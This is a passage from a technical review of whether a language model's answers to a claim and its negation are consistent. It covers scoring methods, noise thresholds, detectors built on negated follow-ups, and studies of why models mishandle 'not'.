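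The log-odds gap accounts for this. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and the log-odds of a coherent pair sum to zero. The gap is the absolute value of the sum. It becomes infinite if either probability is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers have to set limits on the probabilities first, and the limits affect the result. When Li and colleagues used limits of 1% and 99%, the log-odds gap was 1.74 larger for Qwen's first-token readout than for Jev. With limits of 5% and 95%, the difference shrank to 1.24.

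Paleka and colleagues instead use an arbitrage score, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's inconsistency:

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

To see where this comes from, suppose there is a betting market for each statement and the model's probabilities are the opening prices. A trader who changes a price earns the logarithm of the new probability of what actually happens, minus the logarithm of the old one. The trader moves the claim to some probability t and the negation to 1 − t. The total profit is

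log(t / p) + log(t / (1 − q)) if the claim is true, and

log((1 − t) / (1 − p)) + log((1 − t) / q) if it is false.

The trader chooses t so that the profit is the same whether the claim is true or false, and that profit is the arbitrage score. If the model gives the claim 50% and its negation 60%, the trader moves the claim's probability to about 45% and makes 0.010. If the model gives them 89% and 1%, the trader moves the claim's probability to about 97% and makes 0.057, more than five times as much.

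| Claim and negation | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Same side of 50%? | Log-odds gap | Arbitrage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60% | +0.10 | 0.10 | No | 0.41 | 0.010 |
| 89%, 1% | −0.10 | 0.10 | No | 2.50 | 0.057 |
| 51%, 52% | +0.03 | 0.03 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 95%, 45% | +0.40 | 0.40 | No | 2.74 | 0.272 |

Paleka and colleagues count a pair as failed when its arbitrage score is at least 0.01. This rule is much stricter near certainty. The pair 95% and 1% fails even though its sum is only 0.04 away from 1, while 50% and 59% passes with a gap of 0.09. The strictness suits someone who bets or buys insurance on the model's probabilities, since the difference between 95% and 99% can be expensive. That difference matters much less to someone who only wants a yes or no. A higher arbitrage score also doesn't reliably go with worse forecasts. On negation pairs, the correlation was positive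 for one set of questions and negative for another.

### One model, two opposite failures

Li and colleagues built their 480 pairs from 160 items. A hundred of the items asked how two sentences were related: the first might imply the second, contradict it or leave it open. The other 60 asked whether passages from a medical paper supported a yes, a no or a "maybe" to its research question. The researchers asked about each of an item's three possible labels and its negation. This is how Jev and the two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B compared:

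| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute sum gap | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average signed sum gap | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Accepted both | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Rejected both | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

Jev was the most consistent on average while still giving informative answers. Its most probable label matched the reference answer for 63.8% of items, against 56.3% for Qwen's first-token readout. Qwen's verbalized readout had fewer gaps above 0.1 than Jev, but those gaps were much larger.

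The word "not" doesn't explain why Qwen's first-token readout rejected so many pairs, because its average gap was even larger when the question named the other two labels instead. Since exactly one of three labels applies, a coherent model must give single labels an average probability of 1/3 and their complements an average of 2/3. Qwen's first-token probability of "yes" averaged about 0.24 for single labels, 0.50 for complements with "not" and 0.43 for complements without it. All three averages were too low, and the shortfall was largest for complements without "not".

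These averages also show that equal sum gaps can have different causes. Jev and Qwen's verbalized readout both had an average signed gap of +0.054. For Jev, 0.047 of this came from the original claims, to which it gave too much probability, and only 0.007 from the negated ones. For Qwen's verbalized readout, 0.009 came from the original claims and 0.046 from the negated ones. Jev's gap is therefore more informative about errors in the original answers, at least about its average bias. But dividing the gap this way requires questions with a known set of mutually exclusive answers, because a lone claim and its negation don't provide enough information.

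Jev's gaps were mostly on questions where its answer was uncertain. They averaged 0.142 when its probability for the claim was between 30% and 70%, and 0.018 when it was at most 10% or at least 90%. Qwen's first-token gaps averaged 0.296 and 0.272 in the same two groups, so a large gap often appeared alongside a confident answer to the original question. For example, Qwen gave an average probability of 11% to "the label is entailment" (the first sentence implies the second) but only 42% to "the label is not entailment".

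Li and colleagues also compared the gaps on the sentence pairs with human disagreement, since 100 people had labeled each pair. Qwen's first-token gaps tended to be larger on pairs that divided people (a correlation of 0.45). For Jev, the correlation was 0.08, too weak to distinguish from zero. The two systems largely agreed about which labels were likely, with a correlation of 0.87 between their probabilities for the claims, but the sizes of their gaps had a correlation of only 0.18. So the failures depended more on the system and the readout than on the questions.

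A single readout is therefore not enough to show that a language model tends to accept both or reject both. The readout also affects how to interpret a flag. A third of the claims in these data were true, so if the failed pairs had the same mix, the original answer would be wrong in about a third of the pairs where Qwen rejected both and two thirds of those where it accepted both. The actual mix probably differs, because the model's answers carry some information about which claims are true, but the direction of failure could still change flag precision a lot. Anyone who estimates flag precision from a hand-marked sample should use the same readout for the sample and new questions. Li and colleagues tested only one language model, so other models may fail differently.

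### Setting a threshold above the noise floor

If a model's probabilities vary slightly each time it is asked, even a coherent model will rarely give a question and its negation probabilities that sum to exactly one. The noise floor is the sum gap that this random variation would produce alone. To measure it, Li and colleagues asked the same questions twice. Suppose a model gives 70% and 34% on the first run, and 68% and 33% on the second. The sum falls from 1.04 to 1.01, a difference of 0.03. Because both runs vary randomly, this difference is √2 times as large as the variation in one run, so the researchers would divide it by √2 to get 0.021. The noise floor is the average of this number over all the pairs.

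Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its average sum gap of 0.064. Averaging its two runs before computing the gap reduced the gap only to 0.063. The noise floor for Qwen's first-token readout was 0.006, compared with an average gap of 0.293, though the researchers measured that floor on only 20 items. So noise explains little of the inconsistency in either system.

Noise matters more when a model's answers vary a lot between calls. Imel and Qi give the example of a model that answers either 20% or 80%, with equal chance, to both questions. Its average answers are 50% and 50%, which sum to one, yet the average gap between single answers is 0.30. To distinguish the gap between average answers from the average gap between single answers, they drew 80 answers to each question from their three models. With the evidence visible, Llama-3.2-3B had a gap of 0.168 between its average answers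 and 0.184 between single answers, so averaging repeated answers would have removed little of its inconsistency. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer all 80 times.

The noise floor is an average, so it is too low to use as a threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold set at the floor would flag about 42% of the pairs from a perfectly coherent model. Lowering that to 1% requires a threshold of about 3.2 times the floor, or 0.04 for Jev. Setting the threshold directly from the repeated pairs is safer because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. With 480 repeated pairs, the fifth-largest noise value marks roughly the top 1%. Averaging several runs of each question allows a lower threshold, but halving the noise takes four runs of each question, or eight calls per pair.

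A single threshold may also be too low for some probabilities and too high for others. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 1. Someone with enough repeated pairs can set separate thresholds for uncertain and confident answers.

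Paleka and colleagues have a test that makes this adjustment with a formula. A pair fails if

|p + q − 1| > 0.129 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001).

The formula allows a gap of about 0.09 when both answers are near 50%, and about 0.04 when they are near 95% and 5%. It treats the model as if it simulated the world 400 times and reported how often the event happened, and the 0.129 corresponds to a 99% confidence interval. The researchers chose these settings to match their arbitrage threshold of 0.01, not by measuring any model's variation, so a user should compare the allowed gap with how much the model's answers vary across repeated calls.

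For plain yes/no answers, the noise floor is the share of questions on which two runs of the original question disagree. If a coherent model says yes to the claim with probability r, it says yes to the negation with probability 1 − r. It says yes to both with probability r(1 − r) and no to both with the same probability, so it fails the negation check 2r(1 − r) of the time. Two runs of the original question disagree at the same rate. If a model changes its answer on 5% of questions when asked again, a 5% failure rate on the negation check is no evidence of a problem with negation.

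Repeating a question word for word doesn't show how much a paraphrase would change the answer, so Imel and Qi also asked paraphrases. They used claims with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token being red or blue, and the sum gap was two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase. Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, but they cite an audit of Jev in which the gaps from negation were no larger than the changes from rewording. If a paraphrase moves a model's answers by 0.10 on average, a sum gap of 0.08 may not be caused by the negation, even if the noise floor is only 0.01. Someone who plans to withhold flagged answers may need an even higher threshold, depending on how much harm a false alarm would do.

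## Are answers that fail the check more often wrong?

In the available measurements, answers that conflict with a model's other answers tend to be wrong more often than answers that don't. But few of these measurements test a negation check on its own. Researchers who run negation checks often count the contradictions without checking whether the original answers were wrong, and those who build error detectors tend to combine negated questions with reworded questions or rival answers. The size of the effect varies a lot and depends heavily on how well the model answers the second question.

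### Comparing pairs that pass with pairs that fail

The most direct evidence comes from Com2Sense, a test of common sense in which each statement has a similar-looking partner with the opposite answer, much like "Barack Obama has daughters" and "Barack Obama has no daughter". *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reports how often four systems judged single statements correctly and how often they got both statements in a pair right. We can use those two figures to work out how the check would have performed. If a system gets a share s of single statements right and both statements right in a share c of pairs, then it gets exactly one statement right, and so fails the check, in a share 2(s − c) of pairs.

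The best system used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with a method that looks for contradictions in the model's explanations. It got 75.0% of statements right, and both statements right in 68.7% of pairs. It therefore got exactly one statement wrong in 12.6% of pairs, which failed the check, and both wrong in the remaining 18.7%. The other three systems were smaller models trained on labeled examples.

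| System | All answers that are wrong | Pairs that fail | Wrong answers in failing pairs | Wrong answers in passing pairs | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 40.6% | 52.2% | 50% | 30.3% | 64% |
| T5-large | 39.4% | 37.6% | 50% | 33.0% | 48% |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 28.7% | 40.0% | 50% | 14.5% | 70% |
| GPT-3 with maieutic prompting | 25.0% | 12.6% | 50% | 21.4% | 25% |

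The 50% in every row follows from how the table counts answers, not from the experiment. Neither statement in a pair is the original one, so the table counts both, and a failing pair always contains one right and one wrong answer. If a model handles the two questions equally well and does better than chance, its answers in failing pairs must be wrong more often than its answers in passing pairs, so the experiment only measures how large the difference is. For UnifiedQA-3B, an answer from a failing pair was more than three times as likely to be wrong as one from a passing pair. Its errors on the two statements were almost independent, which favors the check.

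GPT-3 with maieutic prompting was the most accurate system, but its passing answers were wrong more often than UnifiedQA-3B's. If its errors had been independent, about 10% of its passing answers would have been wrong, but the actual figure was 21.4%. This is probably because the method removes contradictions before it answers, so its remaining errors are mostly consistent. A consistency check is therefore likely to be less useful when a consistency method produced the answers.

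Com2Sense pairs don't always include a negative word. In a real negation check, the negated question is usually harder than the original, which can almost entirely remove the tendency for answers that fail the check to be wrong more often. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. They favored the right next words on 89–97% of plain prompts but only 53–64% of negated ones.

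Llama-3.1, for instance, had error rates of 4.5% on the original prompts and 45.4% on the negated ones. With these error rates, at most 9% of the answers flagged by a negation check could be wrong. If the two kinds of error were independent, 5.4% would be wrong, hardly more than the 4.5% among all answers. Qwen3 lost less accuracy on negated prompts, with error rates of 11.3% and 36.0%. Under the same assumption, 18.5% of its flagged answers would be wrong, so its flags would be more informative, though about four in five would still be false alarms.

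Some models' second answers may be close to random. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), researchers had models judge whether answers to benchmark questions were correct, and varied which word meant "correct". When "No" meant correct, the average AUROC was 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.58 for Mistral-7B and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-14B. (AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.) When the digit "0" meant correct, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.75. So it could often distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not when it had to approve a right answer by saying "No". A negation check requires much the same thing, because a model that has answered "yes" to a claim must then answer "no" to its negation.

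### Detectors that use negated follow-ups

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to a negation check on open questions. In its system, MetaQA, a model gives a short answer. The same model then writes several rewordings of that answer and the same number of negations, and judges each one separately as true, false or uncertain. Each rejected rewording or accepted negation scores one point, and each uncertain judgment scores half a point. The system flags the original answer if the average score is at least 0.5.

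The researchers report flag precision, flag recall and the base error rate. From these one can calculate how often the unflagged answers were wrong.

| Model and questions | All answers that are wrong | Flag precision | Flag recall | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 18% | 73.9% | 45.9% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 28% | 75.8% | 58.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, FreshQA | 17% | 60.0% | 47.1% | 10% |
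| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 55% | 70.8% | 72.7% | 34% |

With GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a flagged answer was nearly seven times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but the system missed more than half of the wrong answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the 610 questions from HotpotQA require combining several facts. The FreshQA sample had only 155 questions, so its figures are rough.

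These precisions are well above one half. The formula in the first section implies that this can happen only if the second judgment is more accurate than the original answer. On TruthfulQA, the combined verdict of the follow-ups was wrong about 13% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-4o's original answers. The verdict may be more accurate because it averages over about ten follow-ups, so a single misread negation does little harm. Judging a finished statement may also be easier than producing one. A user who asks one yes/no question and its negation gets neither advantage.

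How much the negations contributed is also unclear. If a model accepts all five rewordings of its answer, it reaches the flagging threshold of 0.5 only by accepting all five negations too, so most flags probably depended at least partly on rejected rewordings. The researchers varied the number of follow-ups but did not report results for negations or rewordings alone.

In one of their examples, the follow-ups caught a wrong answer. A model answered that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, and it kept giving that answer when the researchers repeated the question. But it judged rewordings such as "On average, humans use approximately 10% of their brain capacity" to be false. The model also wrote a faulty negation, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", which repeats the original claim. The answer still got a score of 0.75 because most of the other follow-ups gave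 the same result.

MetaQA did better than SelfCheckGPT, a detector that samples several answers to the same question and checks them for disagreement. With GPT-4o, MetaQA's flags had an average precision of 69.9% and recall of 50.4% over the three sets of questions, compared with 62.5% and 30.6% for SelfCheckGPT. But MetaQA's extra questions brought token use with GPT-3.5 to about 1,600 per question, compared with about 100 for the answer alone.

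Maieutic prompting uses negation more explicitly. Jung and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 answered "true" both to "One is a number that comes before zero" and to "One is a number that comes after zero". They therefore trusted a statement only if the model gave opposite answers to it and its negation. They often formed the negation by putting "It is wrong to say that" before the statement.

The method works as follows. To decide whether a claim is true, the model writes several explanations of why it might be true and several of why it might be false. Each explanation then goes through the negation check. If it fails, the model writes explanations for and against that explanation, and those go through the check in turn. The procedure discards any branch that doesn't end in a statement that passes. It also gives each surviving end statement a weight:

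w = (p − q) / (p + q)

Here p is the probability of "true" for the statement, and q is the probability of "true" for its negation. A pair with p at 80% and q at 20% gets a weight of 0.6, while a pair with p at 80% and q at 50% gets 0.23. Finally, a program looks for the combination of true and false labels for all the statements, including the original claim, that satisfies as much of the weighted evidence as possible.

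This raised GPT-3's accuracy substantially on all three sets of questions that the researchers used:

| | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, asked directly | 58.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3, majority vote over repeated answers | 61.4% | 60.8% | 70.5% |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5% | 69.5% | 85.2% |

The improvement came only partly, if at all, from the negation check. The researchers removed or replaced several other parts of the method, and accuracy fell. On Com2Sense, it fell from 72.5% to 68.4% when the model no longer wrote explanations for both possible answers, and to 65.6% when they replaced the separate model that judges how the statements relate. They did not report a version without the negation check. Human graders also rated the explanations that the method accepted as true. For questions that the method answered wrongly, they rated the explanations as fully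 factual in only 42% of cases. They did not grade the discarded explanations, so we can't tell whether statements that failed the check were false more often than those that passed.

Gupta and colleagues' debate system has a similar problem as evidence, because its final accuracy depends on the debate as well as on the contradiction that triggered it.

Other detectors find contradictions without negating the question. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model rephrase each question, put the new versions to the original model and a second one, and counted how often the new answers disagreed with the original. ChatGPT, for example, said that 3691 is not a prime number and made the same mistake when the question was repeated. But when asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", it correctly said yes. On two sets of open questions, the method had AUROCs of 0.880 and 0.772, compared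 with 0.742 and 0.705 for asking the same question repeatedly.

On two sets of yes/no questions, its AUROCs were 0.994 and 0.970, but these figures should be read with caution. One set asked only whether prime numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes, and the wrong answers were all versions of "No, it is not a prime number". A model that said yes to every reworded question would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly without knowing anything about primes. A negated question would reveal the problem, because the model would also say yes to "Is it true that 3691 is not prime?". Reworded and negated questions therefore catch different problems, and good results with reworded questions don't show that negated questions would do as well.

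### Does a contradiction add to what the model's confidence already shows?

Checking the negated question is only worth the extra call if a failed check adds information to the original answer. A user who sees that a model gives a claim a 55% probability already knows to be careful. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested whether contradictions add information beyond the model's confidence in its original answer, using rival answers instead of negations.

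They started from the idea that mentioning a claim can make a model more likely to accept it, especially if the model has little information about the subject. A model that has never encountered the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980" and also 60% to "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1990". These probabilities add up to 120%, but they should total at most 100% because the two claims can't both be true.

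Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 trivia questions, and for each question the researchers added up its confidence in ten candidate answers, each measured in a separate call. The mean and median totals were higher for questions it had answered wrongly. But the two groups overlapped, since some wrong answers had totals near zero and many correct ones had totals above one.

Next, they divided the model's confidence in its own answer by the total whenever the total was above one. If a model gave a claim 80% and its negation 50%, this would reduce the 80% to 80/130, or about 62%. The table shows the AUROC before and after the division, along with the AUROC of self-consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the question repeatedly.

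| Model and task | Own confidence | Divided by the total | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trivia | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trivia | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-3-4B, trivia | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4.1, hard factual questions | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard factual questions | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.748 |
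| Qwen3-8B, claims in biographies | 0.625 | 0.681 | 0.771 |
| Gemma-3-4B, claims in biographies | 0.683 | 0.726 | 0.787 |

The division improved the AUROC in every row, by 0.02 to 0.09, so the rival answers contained extra information. But outside the trivia questions, asking the same question repeatedly worked better. Averaging the two scores gave the best result in most cases. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.879, which even 100 repetitions of the question did not match.

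The benefit depended on using real contradictions. The researchers used a language inference model to give less weight to rivals that repeated each other or didn't conflict with the original answer. Without that step, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B on trivia fell from 0.853 to 0.778, below that of its undivided confidence. Invalid pairs cause the same problem in a negation check, because treating compatible statements as contradictory makes good answers look bad.

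Asking about each candidate in a separate call also mattered, because a model that sees all the candidates at once can make its probabilities add up by simple arithmetic. When the researchers asked for ten guesses and their probabilities in a single reply, Qwen3-8B's AUROC on trivia was only 0.604.

A negation check might capture some of the same information. A model that knows nothing about Kang Ji-hwan should give a high probability to "Kang Ji-hwan was not born in 1980", since most years are wrong. If it also gives 60% to "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980", the two probabilities add up to far more than one. But a negation supplies only one extra number, while this method used several, and a model can misread the "not". Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results support the general idea that contradictions add useful information to a confidence score, but they don't show how much a negation alone would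 add.

### Do larger mismatches go with larger errors?

In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tested current frontier models on questions with known correct probabilities. His main test used the law of total probability instead of negations. This law is a rule for calculating the probability of an event from separate cases.

In one question, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless, and its past record gives a 25.8% chance that it is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall probability must then be

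0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model answered each part in a separate call and also gave the overall probability directly. The mismatch is the difference in log-odds between the direct answer and the answer reconstructed from the parts. Potash compared the size of this mismatch with the error in the direct answer on 130 such tests per model.

| Model | Rank correlation of mismatch and error | Average error, mismatch up to 0.1 | Average error, mismatch above 0.5 | Tests with a mismatch above 0.5 | How often the reconstructed answer was closer in those tests |
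|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 | 64% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 | 28% |

For every model, errors were 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the mismatch was large. If the right answer is 50%, an error of 0.24 means answering about 56%, and an error of 1.15 means answering about 76%. The figures for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are weak evidence by themselves because they come from only two and four tests with large mismatches, respectively.

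Part of this relationship is unavoidable. Let a be the error in the direct answer and d the error in the reconstructed one. The mismatch is a − d, so it can only be large if at least one of the two errors is large. Even if a and d were independent, the size of a − d would be correlated with the size of a, because a − d includes a. If they were also normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. The correlations Potash found are above that, some only slightly. This comparison is rough, because errors that tend to go in the same direction would produce a lower figure.

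The mix of questions probably contributed as well. In 50 of the 130 tests, the question stated every probability, so the model only had to calculate. In the other 80, the model had to interpret phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". The direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. For every type of question, every model's average mismatch was smaller when the question gave the numbers. A large mismatch may therefore be partly a sign of vague wording, which a user could recognize without asking the model anything further.

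The same results show that a mismatch doesn't identify which answer is wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had a large mismatch, the reconstructed answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer was closer in 72% of such cases. Haiku's direct answers in these cases were still 2.6 times as far from the truth as its most consistent ones. But replacing them with the reconstructed answers would usually have made them worse.

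Fluri and colleagues found that many of GPT-3.5-turbo's largest sum gaps on forecasting questions came from misreading the negated question or reporting the probability of the opposite event. Such a mistake produces the largest gap when the original forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For example, a model that answers 95% to both the original and the negated question has a gap of 0.90, even though its original forecast may be sound. The largest gaps may therefore be the least useful warnings of a wrong forecast for models that make this mistake. GPT-4 didn't have this problem on the same questions.

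### What is left to catch when the probabilities sum to one

Potash also checked whether each model's probabilities for a full set of possibilities added up to one. Often there were only two possibilities, such as a source being careful or careless, so the test was close to a negation check. The median deviation from one was at most 0.02 for every model, and it rounded to 0.000 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

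Because the reported gap is a median, up to half of the sums could have been further off, and the study doesn't report whether the answers in those cases were less accurate. But the typical gap was too small to be a useful warning, even though the models' direct answers had average errors of 0.34 to 0.73 in log-odds. Errors of that size are equivalent to answering roughly 58% to 67% when the right answer is 50%. A sum-to-one check probably would have missed most of them.

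This limits how many wrong answers a negation check can find, since it can find at most one per flag. If a model is wrong on 10% of questions and fails 1% of its negation checks, the check can catch at most 10% of the wrong answers, even if every flag is correct. Li and colleagues found large sum gaps in Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests there may be more to catch in models that answer without reasoning. But as models become more consistent, the check has fewer chances to find their remaining mistakes.

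A wrong answer can pass the negation check if the model makes the same mistake on both questions. One question that DeepSeek V4-Pro got wrong described 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery was to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. The right answer was 60.5%. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, which is too high because those batteries came mostly from the better line. Potash's test caught the error because DeepSeek gave the correct probability for each line, and these combine to 60.5%. If DeepSeek had made the same mistake when asked how likely the battery was not to keep most of its capacity, it would have answered 32.65%. The two answers would have summed to 100%, so the negation check would have missed the error.

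## Weak handling of negation as a source of false alarms

A model can correctly answer yes to "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" and still answer yes to "Is it true that Madrid is not the capital of Spain?", because the "not" had too little effect on its second answer. The two answers contradict each other, so the check flags the first one even though it is correct.

A model that ignored every "not" would give the same answer to both questions in every pair. The check would flag every answer, and flag precision (the share of flags that mark wrong answers) would equal the base error rate. Real models ignore only some "not"s. Suppose a model gets 10% of the original questions wrong. When it takes the "not" into account, it fails 10% of the checks, and 40% of those flags mark wrong answers. The table shows what happens if it also ignores some "not"s, equally often for right and wrong original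 answers.

| Negated questions where the model ignores "not" | Pairs that fail | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 28% | 19% |
| 50% | 55% | 13% |

Flag recall rises from 40% to 70% over the same range, but only because the check ends up flagging more than half of all answers.

### How often models miss the "not"

The problem is older than chatbots. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) gave fill-in-the-blank sentences to BERT, a Google model from 2018, and similar systems. BERT's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …". But it could learn the difference. After it was trained to label simple made-up sentences as true or false, it labelled new ones perfectly. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found that larger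 models in the GPT-Neo family were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and more likely to complete "Ibuprofen isn't a type of" with a word like "painkiller". On tests of reasoning with negation, only models with extra training to follow instructions did better than guessing.

Some of that apparent weakness came from errors in the tests. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) checked part of a dataset that Truong and colleagues had used and found many wrong labels. For example, the dataset labeled "a man is smoking" and "a man was not smoking" as contradictory, though the sentences could be about two different men.

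Recent models still repeat their answer when a question is negated. Yoon and colleagues built 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions from six existing benchmarks on facts, logic and images, and tested eight models on about half of the pairs. Each model answered the two questions in separate calls. For the original questions that a model answered correctly, the researchers counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the answers were the same, and its judgments matched the majority of three human judges in 98% of a sample.

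| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Correct answers repeated after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

Every repeat in the last column is a case where the model had the right answer and then mishandled the negation, which is how false alarms arise. Within the Gemma family, larger models did better, the opposite of the earlier pattern, but even the best result was a failure rate of more than a third.

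The six open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If the same is true of yes/no questions, the flags that come from an ignored "not" would mark wrong answers less often than the base error rate, because confident answers are usually right more often than hesitant ones. The table at the start of this section would then make the check look better than it is.

### Why the original answer survives

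Yoon and colleagues also traced what happens inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. Adding a negation to a question shifted the model's internal state just before it answered, in much the same direction whatever the topic. When the researchers subtracted that shift, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

The shift has three effects. Some attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information forward from earlier words, retrieve the original answer ("Madrid") less strongly. Other heads carry forward more information about the kind of answer the question needs, in this case a city. A group of neurons then promotes particular answers of that kind, such as "Paris". These answers stay much the same whatever the original answer was, so the model isn't computing which answer to exclude.

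This can go wrong in two ways. The model may not weaken the original answer enough, which is more likely if it was confident in that answer. Or the stock alternative may be the original answer, as when a model that favors "Paris" has to name a city that is not the capital of France. The same changes took place in failed cases, but they were smaller. When the model changed its answer, the share of one attention head's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% in the original question to 8.6% after the negation. When the model repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Artificially strengthening the changes made the model give a different answer in 42% of the failed cases.

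The researchers then trained Gemma 3-12B to move further from its original answer the more confident it had been. On five held-out benchmarks, the share of answers that changed after a negation rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Accuracy on the original questions stayed almost the same (37.2% before and 37.4% after). The training fixed many contradictions without changing how much the model knew, so those contradictions had not been a sign of missing knowledge.

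*How Language Models Process Negation* gives a different explanation. In the six base models it examined, adding "not" moved the model's preference in the right direction in 95–98% of cases, but attention heads in the later layers pushed it back towards familiar associations, which led to answers such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Blocking those heads at the layer where this worked best raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The two studies disagree about whether the correction is too weak or is overridden, but both found that the models register the "not" even when they answer as if it weren't there.

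Weak handling of negation is a reason to collect probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A model that gives a claim 98% and its negation 60% would answer yes to both questions, but the "not" moved its probability 38 points in the right direction. A model that gives 98% to both would also answer yes twice, but it may have ignored the "not".

### From open-ended questions to yes/no claims

Yoon and colleagues asked open-ended questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Hardly anyone would ask this, so a model might reasonably take the "not" for a slip. The model must also choose among many possible answers, whereas a yes/no question only requires it to reverse its answer. Applying the 37–71% range to yes/no claims is therefore an inference that probably overstates the problem for strong models.

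Asher and Bhar's experiments with older models support the same conclusion. RoBERTa-large filled the blank with the same word whether or not "not" was present in 32 of 51 sentences, and in 10 after training on question answering. With that training, the large models made no mistakes on simple yes/no questions about whether there was a car of a certain color, even when the text said there was no such car. The small models mostly answered no to everything.

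Gu and Chen (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 logic questions that a model could answer with "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", and rephrased each one in four ways, one of which was a simple negation such as "Is the ground not wet?" Consistency on this version ranged from 92.3% to 99.1%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

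Even a low failure rate on negated questions can produce mostly false alarms if the model rarely gets the original questions wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini missed about 4 of the 350 originals but failed the simple negation about 19 times, so at most about one flag in five could have marked a wrong original answer. Some of those failures may come from the wording, since "Is the ground not wet?" can sound like a request for agreement.

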